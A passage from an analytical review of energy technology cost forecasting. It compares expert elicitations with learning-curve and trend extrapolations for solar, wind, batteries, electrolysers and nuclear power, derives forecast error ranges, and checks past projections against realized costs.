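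The global averages depend heavily on China, which cheaply built about two thirds of the world's new wind capacity in 2024. Only 6 of the 97 experts who answered questions about onshore wind in 2020 were forecasting for Asia. They expected costs to fall by 36% by 2035, compared with 22% among those forecasting for Europe. Even the forecast for Asia implies a fall of only 15% by 2025. As with nuclear reactors, a panel drawn mainly from the United States and Europe underestimated how cheaply China would build.

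The panel's ranges have a mixed record too. Its low-cost forecasts were for costs to fall 38–53% by 2035, depending on the kind of wind power. At a steady rate, the largest of these falls would have reached only about 25% by 2025, so both global averages fell further than the panel thought likely. Its high-cost forecasts allowed for slower progress or even rising costs, so a small increase in the United States is less surprising.

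British auctions also show that offshore costs in Europe rose after years of falling. Developers accepted about £40 per megawatt-hour in 2019, made no offshore bids in 2023 and accepted about £59 in 2024 (both prices in 2012 pounds). These prices are for wind farms to be finished years later, so they can't be used to score a forecast for 2025. The only sizeable floating project to win a contract in 2024 got about £140, which is consistent with the 2020 panel's view that floating wind would still cost more in 2025 than fixed turbines had in 2019.

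The panel's forecasts of turbine size have so far been close. It expected the average new onshore turbine to grow from 2.5 megawatts in 2019 to 5.5 in 2035. Steady growth would have meant an average of 3.25 megawatts in 2023, when the American average was 3.4. New offshore turbines in Europe averaged about 10 megawatts in 2024, also near the path to the 17 megawatts the panel expected in 2035.

Wiser and colleagues called for longer tests of this kind. A third survey with the same questions could show whether Western experts now expect the rise in costs to last or treat it as temporary, as the 2020 panel seems to have treated the rapid fall before it. The survey would be more informative if it included more experts from China and a question about interest rates instead of an instruction to ignore them.

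## Elicitations and statistical models scored on the same technologies

In 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon published the first systematic test of expert elicitation against trend extrapolation, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts from both methods with the observed 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Extrapolation was more accurate overall, although both methods overestimated costs for nearly every technology. Verdolini and Diaz Anadon had helped to run or review many of the elicitations, and Way works on statistical forecasts.

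### How the comparison worked

According to CMCC, the researchers collected 25 sets of elicited forecasts, made between 2007 and 2016, and 25 sets of observed data. Together they covered 32 technologies, but only six had both the forecasts and observed costs the test required. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from the European Commission's research news service, lists the six as solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear power, alkaline electrolysers and PEM electrolysers. The list includes nuclear power, so it isn't confined to technologies that became cheap, but it leaves out batteries, carbon capture and biofuels.

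The researchers compared the experts with four statistical models, each a version of Wright's law or Moore's law. For each technology, they chose starting years in the past, measured the trend up to each one and extended it to 2019. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead. The models gave full probability distributions, so the researchers could compare their medians and 5th–95th percentile ranges with the experts'.

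The two methods use different information. Experts can consider developments that do not yet appear in cost data, such as a factory under construction or a promising prototype. A statistical model assumes that the past rate of change is the best guide to the future rate. Forecasts of ten years or less should favor the experts, because the factories and prototypes they know about will affect costs within that time.

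### Converting forecasts for 2030

Most of the elicitations asked about 2030, so scoring them in 2019 requires an assumption about the years in between, such as a steady yearly percentage fall. The central forecast for silicon solar panels in 2007 was a fall from $3.50 to $1.10 per watt by 2030. At a steady yearly percentage fall, that implies a price of $1.91 in 2019, or $2.36 in 2019 dollars.

Applying the same assumption to the ends of a range can make the range too narrow. If the unpredictable part of each year's cost change is independent of other years, uncertainty grows with the square root of time. The range after 5 years should then be 56% as wide as the range after 16 years, but interpolating each end at a steady yearly rate makes it only 31% as wide.

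The size of the experts' error in the 2015 wind survey depends on the interpolation rule. The median expert expected onshore costs to fall by 24% by 2030 and saw a 10% chance of a fall greater than 44%. If the logarithm of cost is normally distributed, the 5th percentile in 2030 is a fall of about 49%. Steady interpolation converts this to a fall of 19% by 2019, and the square-root rule converts it to 26%. Actual costs fell by 28–36%, more than either figure, though the experts could have missed by as little as two percentage points under the square-root rule.

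Steady interpolation can also make a well-calibrated expert look overconfident. If costs follow the square-root rule and a scorer interpolates a perfectly calibrated 20-year forecast to its ninth year, the 90% range will contain only 73% of outcomes. The distortion is smaller if experts are mainly unsure about the long-run rate of decline, because the resulting uncertainty grows in proportion to time.

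### The results

The models' 5th–95th percentile ranges contained the observed 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. Some of the experts' ranges did contain the observed cost, and some of the four models did better than others. The models' medians were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies.

The median forecasts from every method were higher than the observed cost for five of the six technologies. CMCC does not name the sixth, but it is probably nuclear power, because nuclear costs rose faster in the 2010s than experts and learning curves had projected.

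The elicitations in the table below give a rough check on this pattern. Where the experts did not forecast 2019 or 2020 directly, the calculation assumes a steady yearly change. The realized prices for solar panels are about $0.25 per watt for Chinese panels and $0.40 in the United States. For electrolysers, they are the ranges the International Energy Agency gave in 2019, which were $500 to $1,400 per kilowatt for alkaline systems and $1,100 to $1,800 for PEM.

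| Elicitation | Forecast for 2019 or 2020 divided by realized cost |
|---|---|
| Solar panels, 2007 | 5.9–9.4 |
| Onshore wind, 2015 | 1.25–1.41 |
| Fixed offshore wind, 2015 | 1.25–1.76 |
| Alkaline electrolysers, 2014 | 0.75–2.1 |
| PEM electrolysers, 2014 | 0.93–1.5 |
| Large reactors, 2010, against Vogtle | 0.50 |
| Large reactors, 2010, against recent Chinese budgets | 2.0–2.4 |

The solar and wind forecasts were clearly too high. Compared with the geometric midpoints of the agency's ranges, the electrolyser forecasts were too high by factors of about 1.3 and 1.2, but the ranges are wide enough that these forecasts could instead have been too low.

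Extrapolation would have reduced the solar error but not removed it. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the costs of solar power, wind and batteries have fallen at close to 10% a year for several decades. Starting from $3.50 in 2007, that rate gives $1.22 in 2019 dollars, which is 3.0 to 4.9 times the realized price, compared with 5.9 to 9.4 times for the experts' figure. This is not a true backtest, because the 10% rate is partly based on data from after 2007.

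For one technology, which CMCC does not name either, the experts' median was at least as close to the observed value as the models'. That technology may be offshore wind, because extending its trend from before 2014 would probably have meant forecasting a rise in cost.

Experts may be cautious partly because they fear ridicule. Ajay Gambhir, who led the review of forecasting methods discussed earlier, told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power had achieved one. Someone running a statistical model does not face that risk. Gambhir also warned that material shortages could stop prices from falling further, a limit that a model would miss if it only continued a trend.

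### Whether the test favoured the models

In their own backtests, Way and colleagues measured each trend using earlier data, then gave Wright's law the actual later deployment, which forecasters could not have known at the time. If Meng and colleagues did the same in 2021, the models based on Wright's law had an unfair advantage over the experts.

Moore's law uses only past costs, so comparing it with Wright's law shows how much knowing future production improves forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that Wright's law should in principle forecast better because it uses this extra information, but finds that the errors of the two laws are highly correlated. Way and colleagues report similar accuracy for the two laws in backtests. Knowing future production therefore seems to help little on average.

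Solar and wind power show why. World solar capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 1999 to 23 in 2009 and about 600 in 2019, or about 4.5 doublings in the first decade and 4.7 in the second. At a 20% learning rate, a forecaster in 2009 who assumed capacity would keep growing at its past pace would have predicted a 63% fall in cost, and one who knew the actual deployment would have predicted 65%.

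For wind power, a learning-curve forecast would have been less accurate if it had used the actual growth in capacity instead of assuming that earlier growth would continue. Capacity doubled about 3.5 times in the decade to 2009, but only twice in the decade to 2019. At a 15% learning rate, continuing the earlier growth gives a 43% fall in cost, while the actual growth gives 28%. The global average cost of onshore wind fell by about half between 2010 and 2019.

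The test may have been less fair to the experts in its choice of observed costs, which CMCC describes as global. A model fitted to global costs also forecasts global costs, but most of the experts were American or European and were probably thinking of their own markets. In the table above, using Chinese panel prices instead of American ones raises the experts' error on solar panels from a factor of 5.9 to 9.4. The models would therefore have some advantage even if the experts had judged their own markets correctly.

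The models also depend on human choices, such as which learning curve to use, which Atouife and Jenkins examined for electrolysers. Two of the six technologies are electrolysers, and Way and colleagues found that their forecasts for PEM electrolysers were less accurate than those for solar, wind and batteries. They attribute this to short and volatile cost data, which also gave the electrolyser forecasts wide ranges.

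### How much six technologies can show

The statistical models were closer on five of the six technologies, which is fairly weak evidence that they forecast better, even if the six results are independent. If the two methods were equally good, the models would still be closer on at least five of the six about one time in nine.

The results for the six technologies are also unlikely to be independent. Meng and colleagues suggest that all the methods underestimated progress because climate policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would affect several technologies at once. If the six technologies' errors have an average correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information about a method's average error as the errors of 1.7 independent technologies would.

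Lower forecasts also look more accurate when nearly every forecast is too high, as with the "leading" wind experts. The 2021 study scored all its forecasts in a single year, at the end of a decade of unusually fast progress in renewable energy. If progress had been slow, the experts' higher medians might have been more accurate.

This objection applies less to the coverage result, because a well-calibrated range should usually contain the outcome in both good and bad decades. The result also agrees with other evidence of overconfidence, including Capen's almanac experiment and the wind survey. But a change that affects the whole sector can push many outcomes outside their ranges at once, so data from a single year are a weak test of calibration too.

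According to CMCC, the researchers cautioned that the result does not show that models beat experts in all or even most cases. They recommended testing more technologies over longer periods and doing more work on reducing experts' overconfidence.

In a seventh case, the trend again came closer than the experts. In 2012, the European battery panel's central forecast was that a pack would cost $408 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, compared with about $500 at the time. A steady decline to that level implies a cost of $515 in 2019, in 2019 dollars. Continuing the 10% trend gives $266, and the actual figure was $161. The experts were too high by a factor of 3.2 and the trend by a factor of 1.7, although the 10% rate again includes some hindsight.

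A 2025 article, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, makes a similar case using published forecasts instead of elicitations. It cites a database of about 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which together point to a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a level prices had already reached in 2024. The article recommends learning curves as the default method because a 28% learning rate fits past battery prices almost perfectly.

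A close fit to past data does not show that a method forecasts well. The article's forecast, $27 in 2050, also depends on a judgment about deployment. At a 28% learning rate, going from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings of cumulative production. If production kept growing at its past rate of 60% a year, those doublings would take only six years, so the forecast must assume growth will slow sharply.

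Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, warn that forecasters often fit their models too closely to past data, choose data selectively and add assumptions to suit the case. Using whichever of the four models did best in 2019 for the next forecast would risk fitting too closely to past data.

### The forecasts for 2030

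Meng and colleagues also used both methods to forecast the costs of ten technologies in 2030. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The models forecast lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, which manufacturers make in many small, near-identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones.

Solar panel and battery prices have so far supported the lower forecasts. After inflation, the American price of solar panels fell by about 8% a year between 2019 and 2026, and the Chinese price by about 15%. Battery pack prices fell from about $203 per kilowatt-hour in 2019 to $108 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars, or about 10% a year. A forecast that extended the long-run trend from 2019 would have been close to the actual price for batteries and slightly too low for American solar panels.

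The higher forecasts fit reactor costs in the United States and Europe but not in China, where reactors are much cheaper. A model fitted to Western costs would therefore have overestimated costs in China.

Electrolysers are harder to fit into this pattern. Factories make the stacks in many similar units, and the costs of such modular technologies are expected to fall steeply. But recent estimates for complete projects, about $2,000 per kilowatt for alkaline and $3,000 for PEM, are above the ranges that the International Energy Agency gave in 2019. Some of the increase may come from counting more of the construction work.

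Splitting a technology into parts explains some of these differences. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) does this using solar data from 65 countries and onshore wind data from 68. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 12% a year, and so has the cost of everything else in a solar plant, including installation and permits. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Making a product in a factory therefore does not guarantee that the cost of installing it will fall, and a forecaster who applies the turbine trend to the whole wind farm will be too optimistic.

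Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that the cost of wind power will approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour in 2020 dollars. But IRENA's global average for 2024 was already lower, at about $28 in the same dollars. IRENA's average depends heavily on China, where turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones, so the two figures may describe different mixes of countries. In an earlier paper, Way, Farmer and colleagues said there was no empirical evidence for such minimum costs and did not use them.

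The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law may also start to matter more. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps falling exponentially, as Moore's law assumes, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law, with deployment slowing as the market fills up. They regard the best forecasting method as an open question.

### Using experts and trends together

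*Testing and improving technology forecasts for better climate policy* (Trancik, 2021) is a commentary on the 2021 study, published in the same journal. It argues that governments need accurate forecasts to decide which technologies to support and what carbon price is reasonable. Poor forecasts waste public money and slow efforts to limit climate change. Trancik asks what might have happened if forecasters in 1990 had been more accurate about the technologies that later became cheap. Under Wright's law, a forecast can influence its own accuracy, because a government that expects solar power to become cheap may buy more of it, which would lower its cost.

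The commentary also notes that forecasting would be much easier if every technology improved at the same pace. Solar power and lithium-ion batteries have become more than 95% cheaper, while American nuclear reactors have become more expensive, and researchers still don't fully understand why the rates differ. Extrapolation doesn't require an explanation because it measures each technology's own rate, but it works only for technologies with past data. For a new technology, the forecaster has to decide which existing one it most resembles.

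Experts may be more useful for that decision than for forecasting costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, asks experts to rate the traits of different kinds of geothermal plant instead of forecasting their costs. This approach relies on evidence that costs fall more slowly for complex designs and those that builders must adapt to each site. Experts judge how complex and customised a plant is, and the learning rate then comes from the record of similar technologies.

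This method asks experts about engineering, where the solar and wind specialists were more accurate than on price. Someone must still forecast deployment, and a wrong rating would lead to the wrong learning rate. It will take years to find out whether the method forecasts geothermal costs more accurately than asking experts for them directly.

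## How accurate trend extrapolation has been across many technologies

Six technologies are too few to show how reliable trend forecasts are. Researchers based mostly at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford have backtested trend forecasts for more than 50 technologies, from transistors to beer, and used the errors to calculate how wide a forecast range should be. For a typical technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, the top of the 95% range for its cost ten years ahead is about ten times the bottom.

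### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, in series of 10 to 39 years. They included every series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and had no missing years. They then backtested six formulas on the data.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
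| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse in the short term |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors |

The Nordhaus formula, which predicts costs from both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so their effects can't be told apart in the data, and small random variations change the forecast a lot. Goddard's formula, which uses annual production, did only moderately worse than Wright's law, which uses cumulative production. This suggests that much of the fall in costs comes from making more each year, not just from accumulated experience.

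Sahal's explanation for the near tie between Wright's law and Moore's law fits these data, since cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. Nagy and colleagues checked this by measuring Wright's exponent directly, and found that it nearly matched the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth across the data set. The steady exponential growth also limits the test, because telling the two laws apart would take more technologies whose production had sped up or stalled.

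Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A forecaster therefore needs a way to tell in advance how reliable the trend is for a particular technology.

### Deriving the error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supplied one by changing how Moore's law treats surprises. The usual method draws a straight line through the logarithm of past costs and treats any departure from the line as temporary. They instead assumed that each surprise permanently shifts the path. If y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, then

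y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t+1).

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if costs are falling, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest cost plus τ times the estimated μ.

One of the two sources of forecast error is new shocks. Each year's shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add, so τ years contribute K²τ to the variance of the forecast error.

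The other is that the forecaster has estimated μ from a limited record. With m yearly changes (m now counts data, and is no longer the rate of decline), the estimate is their average, which has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in μ by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This contributes K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

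The two parts are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the true rate of decline matters more than future shocks. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record, so the range should be based on Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

The formula still needs a correction, because a year of unusually fast decline tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond represent this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. A shock v then moves the long-run cost by (1 + θ)v, while the variance of a single year's change rises only by a factor of 1 + θ². For long records and distant forecasts, the correction therefore multiplies the error variance by about

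(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 best matched the errors in their backtest. This value nearly doubles the variance and widens the range by almost 40% on a logarithmic scale.

### A ten-year forecast

Suppose a device costs $100 today, its cost has been falling at a rate of μ = -0.10 a year, and the record contains 15 yearly changes. Volatility, K, tends to be higher for technologies that improve faster, and the relationship Farmer and Lafond measured puts it at about 0.10 for this rate. The median forecast for ten years ahead is $100 × e^(-1), or $37. The table shows how the 95% range widens as each source of error is added.

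| Sources of error included | Variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 0.100 | $20–68 |
| And error in the measured rate | 0.167 | $17–82 |
| And error in the measured volatility | 0.167 | $15–88 |
| And correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 0.298 | $11–119 |

The last row uses the full formula, which multiplies the variance by 1.79 here, instead of the 1.90 given by the approximation. With the full formula, there is about a 4% chance that the device will cost more in ten years than it does now, despite 15 years of decline.

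A longer record narrows the range only a little, because knowing the past better doesn't remove future shocks. With 40 yearly changes, the range would be $14–96. With only five, it would be roughly $5–266, which is too wide to be much use to a planner.

These ranges are wider than most experts'. The 10th–90th percentile range in the last row is $18–77, a span of 160% of the median. The solar experts' average span was 89%, although most of their forecasts were for about 20 years ahead. Levelized costs may be less volatile than the price of a device, which would justify some of the difference.

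### The same calculation for Wright's law

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* derives the equivalent formula for a forecaster who uses cumulative production. The yearly change in log cost is now Wright's exponent times the yearly growth in log cumulative production, plus a shock with standard deviation σ. The variance of the forecast error, before any correction for correlated shocks, is

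σ²[τ + (total future growth)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth)].

If production grows at the same constant rate before and after the forecast, the fraction becomes τ²/m and the formula matches the one for Moore's law. Wright's law then has an advantage only if σ is smaller than K. For solar panels, σ was 0.145 and K was 0.153.

Wright's law does better when production growth has been erratic, because variation in growth makes the effect of production easier to estimate. In the example above, if cumulative production grew by an average of 30% a year with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the sum of squared growth rates would be twice as large as under steady growth. This would halve the variance due to error in the measured rate. Without correlated shocks, the total variance would fall from 0.167 to 0.133, and the range would be about 11% narrower on a log scale.

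Even this modest gain is rare, because a year of high production adds little to a large existing total, so cumulative production grows more steadily than annual production. When annual production grows by 10% a year on average, the variance of growth in cumulative production is only about 5% of the variance of growth in annual production.

Wright's law has a stronger advantage when production is about to depart from its past trend, provided the forecaster foresees the change and production causes the fall in cost.

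### How well the predicted errors matched

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies. They chose to base each forecast on only the latest five yearly changes. This made the forecasts less accurate but gave them 6,391 to score, at up to 20 years ahead. Many of these forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. To allow for this, they simulated thousands of artificial data sets of the same size and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

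The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. Without the correction for correlated shocks, the predicted squared errors were too small by a factor of about two. With the correction, set at θ = 0.63, the predicted and actual squared errors agreed closely from the third year to the twentieth, and the full distribution of errors was close enough to the predicted distribution to pass the test.

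Some of this agreement is expected because the researchers chose θ to match the errors. But changing θ mostly raises or lowers the whole curve, so the curve could easily have failed to match the errors at 20 different horizons. When the researchers estimated θ directly from each series, the average was only 0.25, which the test rejected. They could not tell whether the short series had distorted this average or the model was wrong in some other way.

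Trend extrapolations more than about 11 years ahead tended to predict slightly larger cost declines than occurred. The evidence for this bias is limited because few data series were long enough to test such distant forecasts. Experts forecasting the costs of solar panels and batteries made the opposite mistake, predicting declines that were too small.

The Wright's-law version passed a similar test on 51 technologies. The researchers set the carry-over between shocks at 0.19, the average across their series. Matching the forecast errors suggested a value nearer 0.4, but they considered that method biased. Way and colleagues also use 0.19 for their energy forecasts. If 0.4 is more accurate, their forecast ranges should be about 11% wider on a log scale.

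### Where extrapolation can fail

Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies partly with hindsight. They started with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power and nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. They applied this filter to the complete series, including the years they later used to score forecasts. A technology that improved for a decade and then became more expensive could therefore be excluded, although a forecaster at the end of that decade would have had no reason to exclude it. As a result, the backtest probably understates the risk that a decline will stop.

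This matters because steady improvement is unusual. Way and colleagues say the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of the series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond got similar results after randomly removing half the technologies, but that test can't show what would have happened with technologies that were never in the database.

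The formula also assumes a constant underlying rate of decline. Some evidence supports this. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, whereas older data would make forecasts worse if rates often changed. There are clear exceptions, though. The cost of building American coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980, and wind power departed from its historical learning rate after 2014. The backtest includes breaks of this kind, so the forecast ranges allow for breaks of ordinary size and frequency.

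New technologies are harder to forecast because they have little or no record. The error formula gives no finite variance when the record has three or fewer yearly changes, and it is only a rough guide when there are fewer than about 15. Forecasters can use the record of a similar technology instead, but the formula doesn't account for the risk of choosing the wrong one.

Forecasts of production have been much less reliable than forecasts of cost. In the study that tested Wright's law, an illustrative forecast for solar panels assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its historical rate, about 37% a year. Between 2019 and 2025, installed solar capacity grew by about 26% a year, reaching 2,392 gigawatts according to IRENA. With the exponent measured in the study, cost would fall by 11.4% a year at the faster growth rate and by 8.4% at the slower one. After ten years, cost would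 be 40% higher with the slower growth than with the faster.

Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy in the same way and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. If it performed like the average new plant, the solar capacity installed by the end of 2025 would generate about 3,400 terawatt-hours a year, less than 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path, and gave no error range for this projection.

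Way and colleagues avoid forecasting production by calculating costs separately for three scenarios. In the fastest scenario, solar, wind and batteries keep growing at somewhat below their long-run rates for about a decade, then slow to 2% a year once they dominate the energy system. The 95% range for the cost of solar power in 2050 under this scenario is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. This range doesn't account for the possibility that the world follows a different scenario.

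Falling costs may cause production to grow, rather than the reverse. Suppose that laboratory research makes a technology 10% cheaper each year, and that each 1% fall in price raises sales by 3%. Production then grows by about 30% a year, and a researcher who compares cost with cumulative production will measure a learning rate of about 21%. Forecasts based on that rate will be accurate for as long as the pattern lasts, but government subsidies for purchases won't lower costs, because production has no effect on cost in this example. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* says the correlation is well established but the causal link is not. Both effects probably operate for solar panels, and a backtest of forecasts can't separate them.

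### Solar forecasts against recent costs

Several of these papers made solar forecasts that can now be checked. Using prices up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost $0.06 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and $0.02 in 2030. Their ranges of $0.03–0.12 for 2020 and $0.004–0.11 for 2030 show how much error they expected, but they didn't state how likely the cost was to fall within them. They noted that electricity from large plants cost about two thirds as much. Applying that ratio, and assuming the cost falls by the same percentage each year between 2020 and 2030, gives a forecast for large plants of $0.023 per kilowatt-hour in 2025.

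Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel prices, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used 33 yearly price changes, a decline of 10% a year and a volatility of 0.15. Their formula gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Way and colleagues start from 2020, when the global average cost of solar power was about $57 per megawatt-hour. In their fastest scenario, costs at first keep falling at their existing rate of roughly 10% a year, which implies about $34 in 2025.

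The table compares these forecasts with the global averages for large plants and the 2026 panel prices that Fazal reported. Nagy and colleagues' figures are in 2010 dollars, Farmer and Lafond's are in 2013 dollars, and Way and colleagues' are in 2020 dollars.

| Forecast | Forecast cost | Realized cost | Forecast divided by realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues, large plants, 2020 | $0.040 per kWh | $0.048 | 0.83 |
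| Nagy and colleagues, large plants, 2025 | $0.023 per kWh | $0.030 | 0.77 |
| Farmer and Lafond, panels, 2026, American price | $0.22 per watt | $0.21 | 1.1 |
| Farmer and Lafond, panels, 2026, Chinese price | $0.22 per watt | $0.08 | 2.9 |
| Way and colleagues, large plants, 2025 | $34 per MWh | $35 | 0.95 |

Most of these forecasts are close, especially compared with the elicited median for 2030, which was 5.7 times the global average cost in 2025. The Chinese panel price is well below Farmer and Lafond's median but inside their 95% range of $0.04 to $1.21. The top of that range is about thirty times the bottom, so a price falling inside it is only weak evidence that the formula is well calibrated. The forecasts also all concern one technology, which researchers already knew was a striking success when they chose it as their example.

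Nagy and colleagues' forecast was less accurate for the household systems it was meant to cover. Without subsidies, rooftop solar power in the United States still generally costs more than $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, at least twice the inflation-adjusted forecast for 2025. Panel prices fell roughly as expected, but the cost of selling and installing panels on American roofs did not fall as fast.

Nagy and colleagues' forecast for large plants was also helped by its starting point. Solar prices had risen in the years before 2009, but the forecast started from the long-run trend line instead of the latest price. This treated the rise as temporary, which turned out to be correct when the silicon shortage ended. Farmer and Lafond's method starts from the latest price. It is more accurate on average across technologies, but it can be too pessimistic after a temporary shortage.

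Since 2023, the cost of solar electricity has stopped following the trend. According to PV Tech's *IRENA* (2024), the global average fell by 12% in 2023 to $44 per megawatt-hour, about a tenth below the path that Way and colleagues' trend implies from 2020. IRENA reported that it then rose by 0.6% in 2024, although the cost of building plants fell by more than 10%. It did not change in 2025, even though building costs fell another 6%. IRENA attributes this mainly to more expensive finance, along with slightly lower output per unit of capacity.

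Way and colleagues chose to extrapolate levelized cost partly because its trend already reflects changes in interest rates and output, which would be hard to forecast separately. But if interest rates were falling while the trend was measured, extrapolating it builds in a continued fall. Solar power's cost was below the trend in 2023, but after two flat years it no longer is. The same extrapolation from 2020 gives a forecast of $20 for 2030, which will be a little over half the actual cost if the cost stays flat until then.

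## Forecasts by energy agencies, energy models and long-range technology studies

Like the elicited experts, energy agencies and modellers have mostly overestimated the future costs of solar power, wind power and batteries. The average climate-economy model projected a slower fall in solar costs than the specialists questioned in 2007 did. Forecasts of other technologies don't show this bias, since long-range forecasters have predicted new inventions too early at least as often as too late.

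### Projections published since 2020

*Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) collected cost projections from 40 studies published in 2020 or later, covering more than 150 scenarios. Most of the studies came from agencies, companies and academic modellers, but one was the 2020 wind survey. The paper compared the projections with market data from IRENA for solar farms and wind, Lazard for rooftop solar and BloombergNEF for batteries. The table shows its figures for capital cost.

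| Technology | Recent cost | Projected for 2030 | Projected for 2050 | 2030 projection divided by recent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms, per kW | $500 | $350–1,050 | $160–630 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Rooftop solar, per kW | $883 | $530–1,010 | $330–685 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Onshore wind, per kW | $1,300 | $940–1,660 | $820–1,570 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Offshore wind, per kW | $3,500 | $1,700–3,700 | $1,300–2,900 | 0.5–1.1 |
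| Batteries, per kWh | $100 | $125–180 | $75–115 | 1.3–1.8 |

The reviewers conclude that almost all the projections are too pessimistic, and that solar farms and batteries already cost roughly what most studies expect for 2050. Their ranges clearly support this only for batteries, where every typical projection for 2030 is above the recent cost. However, some of the highest battery projections include permits and land, which a battery price leaves out. For the other technologies, the recent cost is within the range for 2030, so the projections could turn out too high or too low.

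The reviewers' 2023 figure of $500 per kilowatt for solar farms is also doubtful. Their stated source, IRENA, gave a global average of $758. Even the highest projections for 2050 were slightly below that, although the average has since fallen below them after further declines in 2024 and 2025. The reviewers also write that the levelized cost of solar power fell to a third of its starting value during 2023, whereas IRENA reported a fall of 12%.

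Projections of levelized cost were too high for solar farms and onshore wind, and close to the actual cost for offshore wind. They were too low for rooftop solar, where the actual average was above even the highest projections. This may be partly because Lazard's figures for actual costs are for the United States, where selling and installing rooftop systems is unusually expensive, while the projections cover many countries.

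Newer projections are lower than older ones. In 2015, NREL projected that electricity from a large American solar plant would cost $91 per megawatt-hour in 2050, in 2024 dollars. Its estimate for 2020 was already down to about $60 in the same dollars. The 2024 edition projects $21 for 2050, 77% lower than the 2015 projection. The projection for onshore wind fell from $51 to $26, and for offshore wind from $134 to $75.

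Like the second wind panel, the forecasters may simply have started from a lower cost, so these revisions don't prove that they have become better at judging the rate of progress. Most of the solar projections still show costs falling much more slowly after 2030, and it is too early to check whether they will.

Only a handful of the 40 studies explained their methods, but almost all of those used learning curves. Using Wright's law therefore did not prevent overly pessimistic forecasts. One European projection assumed that solar modules become 25% cheaper with each doubling of production, while another assumed about 10% in the short term. The International Energy Agency's battery projection used a learning rate of 16%, which the reviewers don't consider clearly wrong, but applied it to 2015 battery costs. The solar experts in the elicitations had also started from a price that soon proved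 too high.

### Climate-economy models

Climate-economy models combine an energy system with a simplified economy, and many calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Governments rely on them through the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of the cost of building solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, while actual costs fell by 15% a year.

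Over ten years, the average projected decline of 2.6% a year leaves the cost at 77% of its starting level, while the actual decline of 15% a year leaves it at 20%. The average projection was therefore too high by a factor of 3.9, and a projection based on a 6% annual decline would still have been too high by a factor of 2.7. The errors in the 2,905 projections are not all independent, because each team ran its model hundreds of times with different settings.

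The solar specialists questioned in 2007 did better than the models. Their central forecast implied that panel prices would fall by about 5% a year, nearly twice as fast as in the average model. The comparison is rough because the experts forecast panels alone and covered a different period, but it gives no reason to think that using a climate-economy model instead of the elicitation would have improved the forecast.

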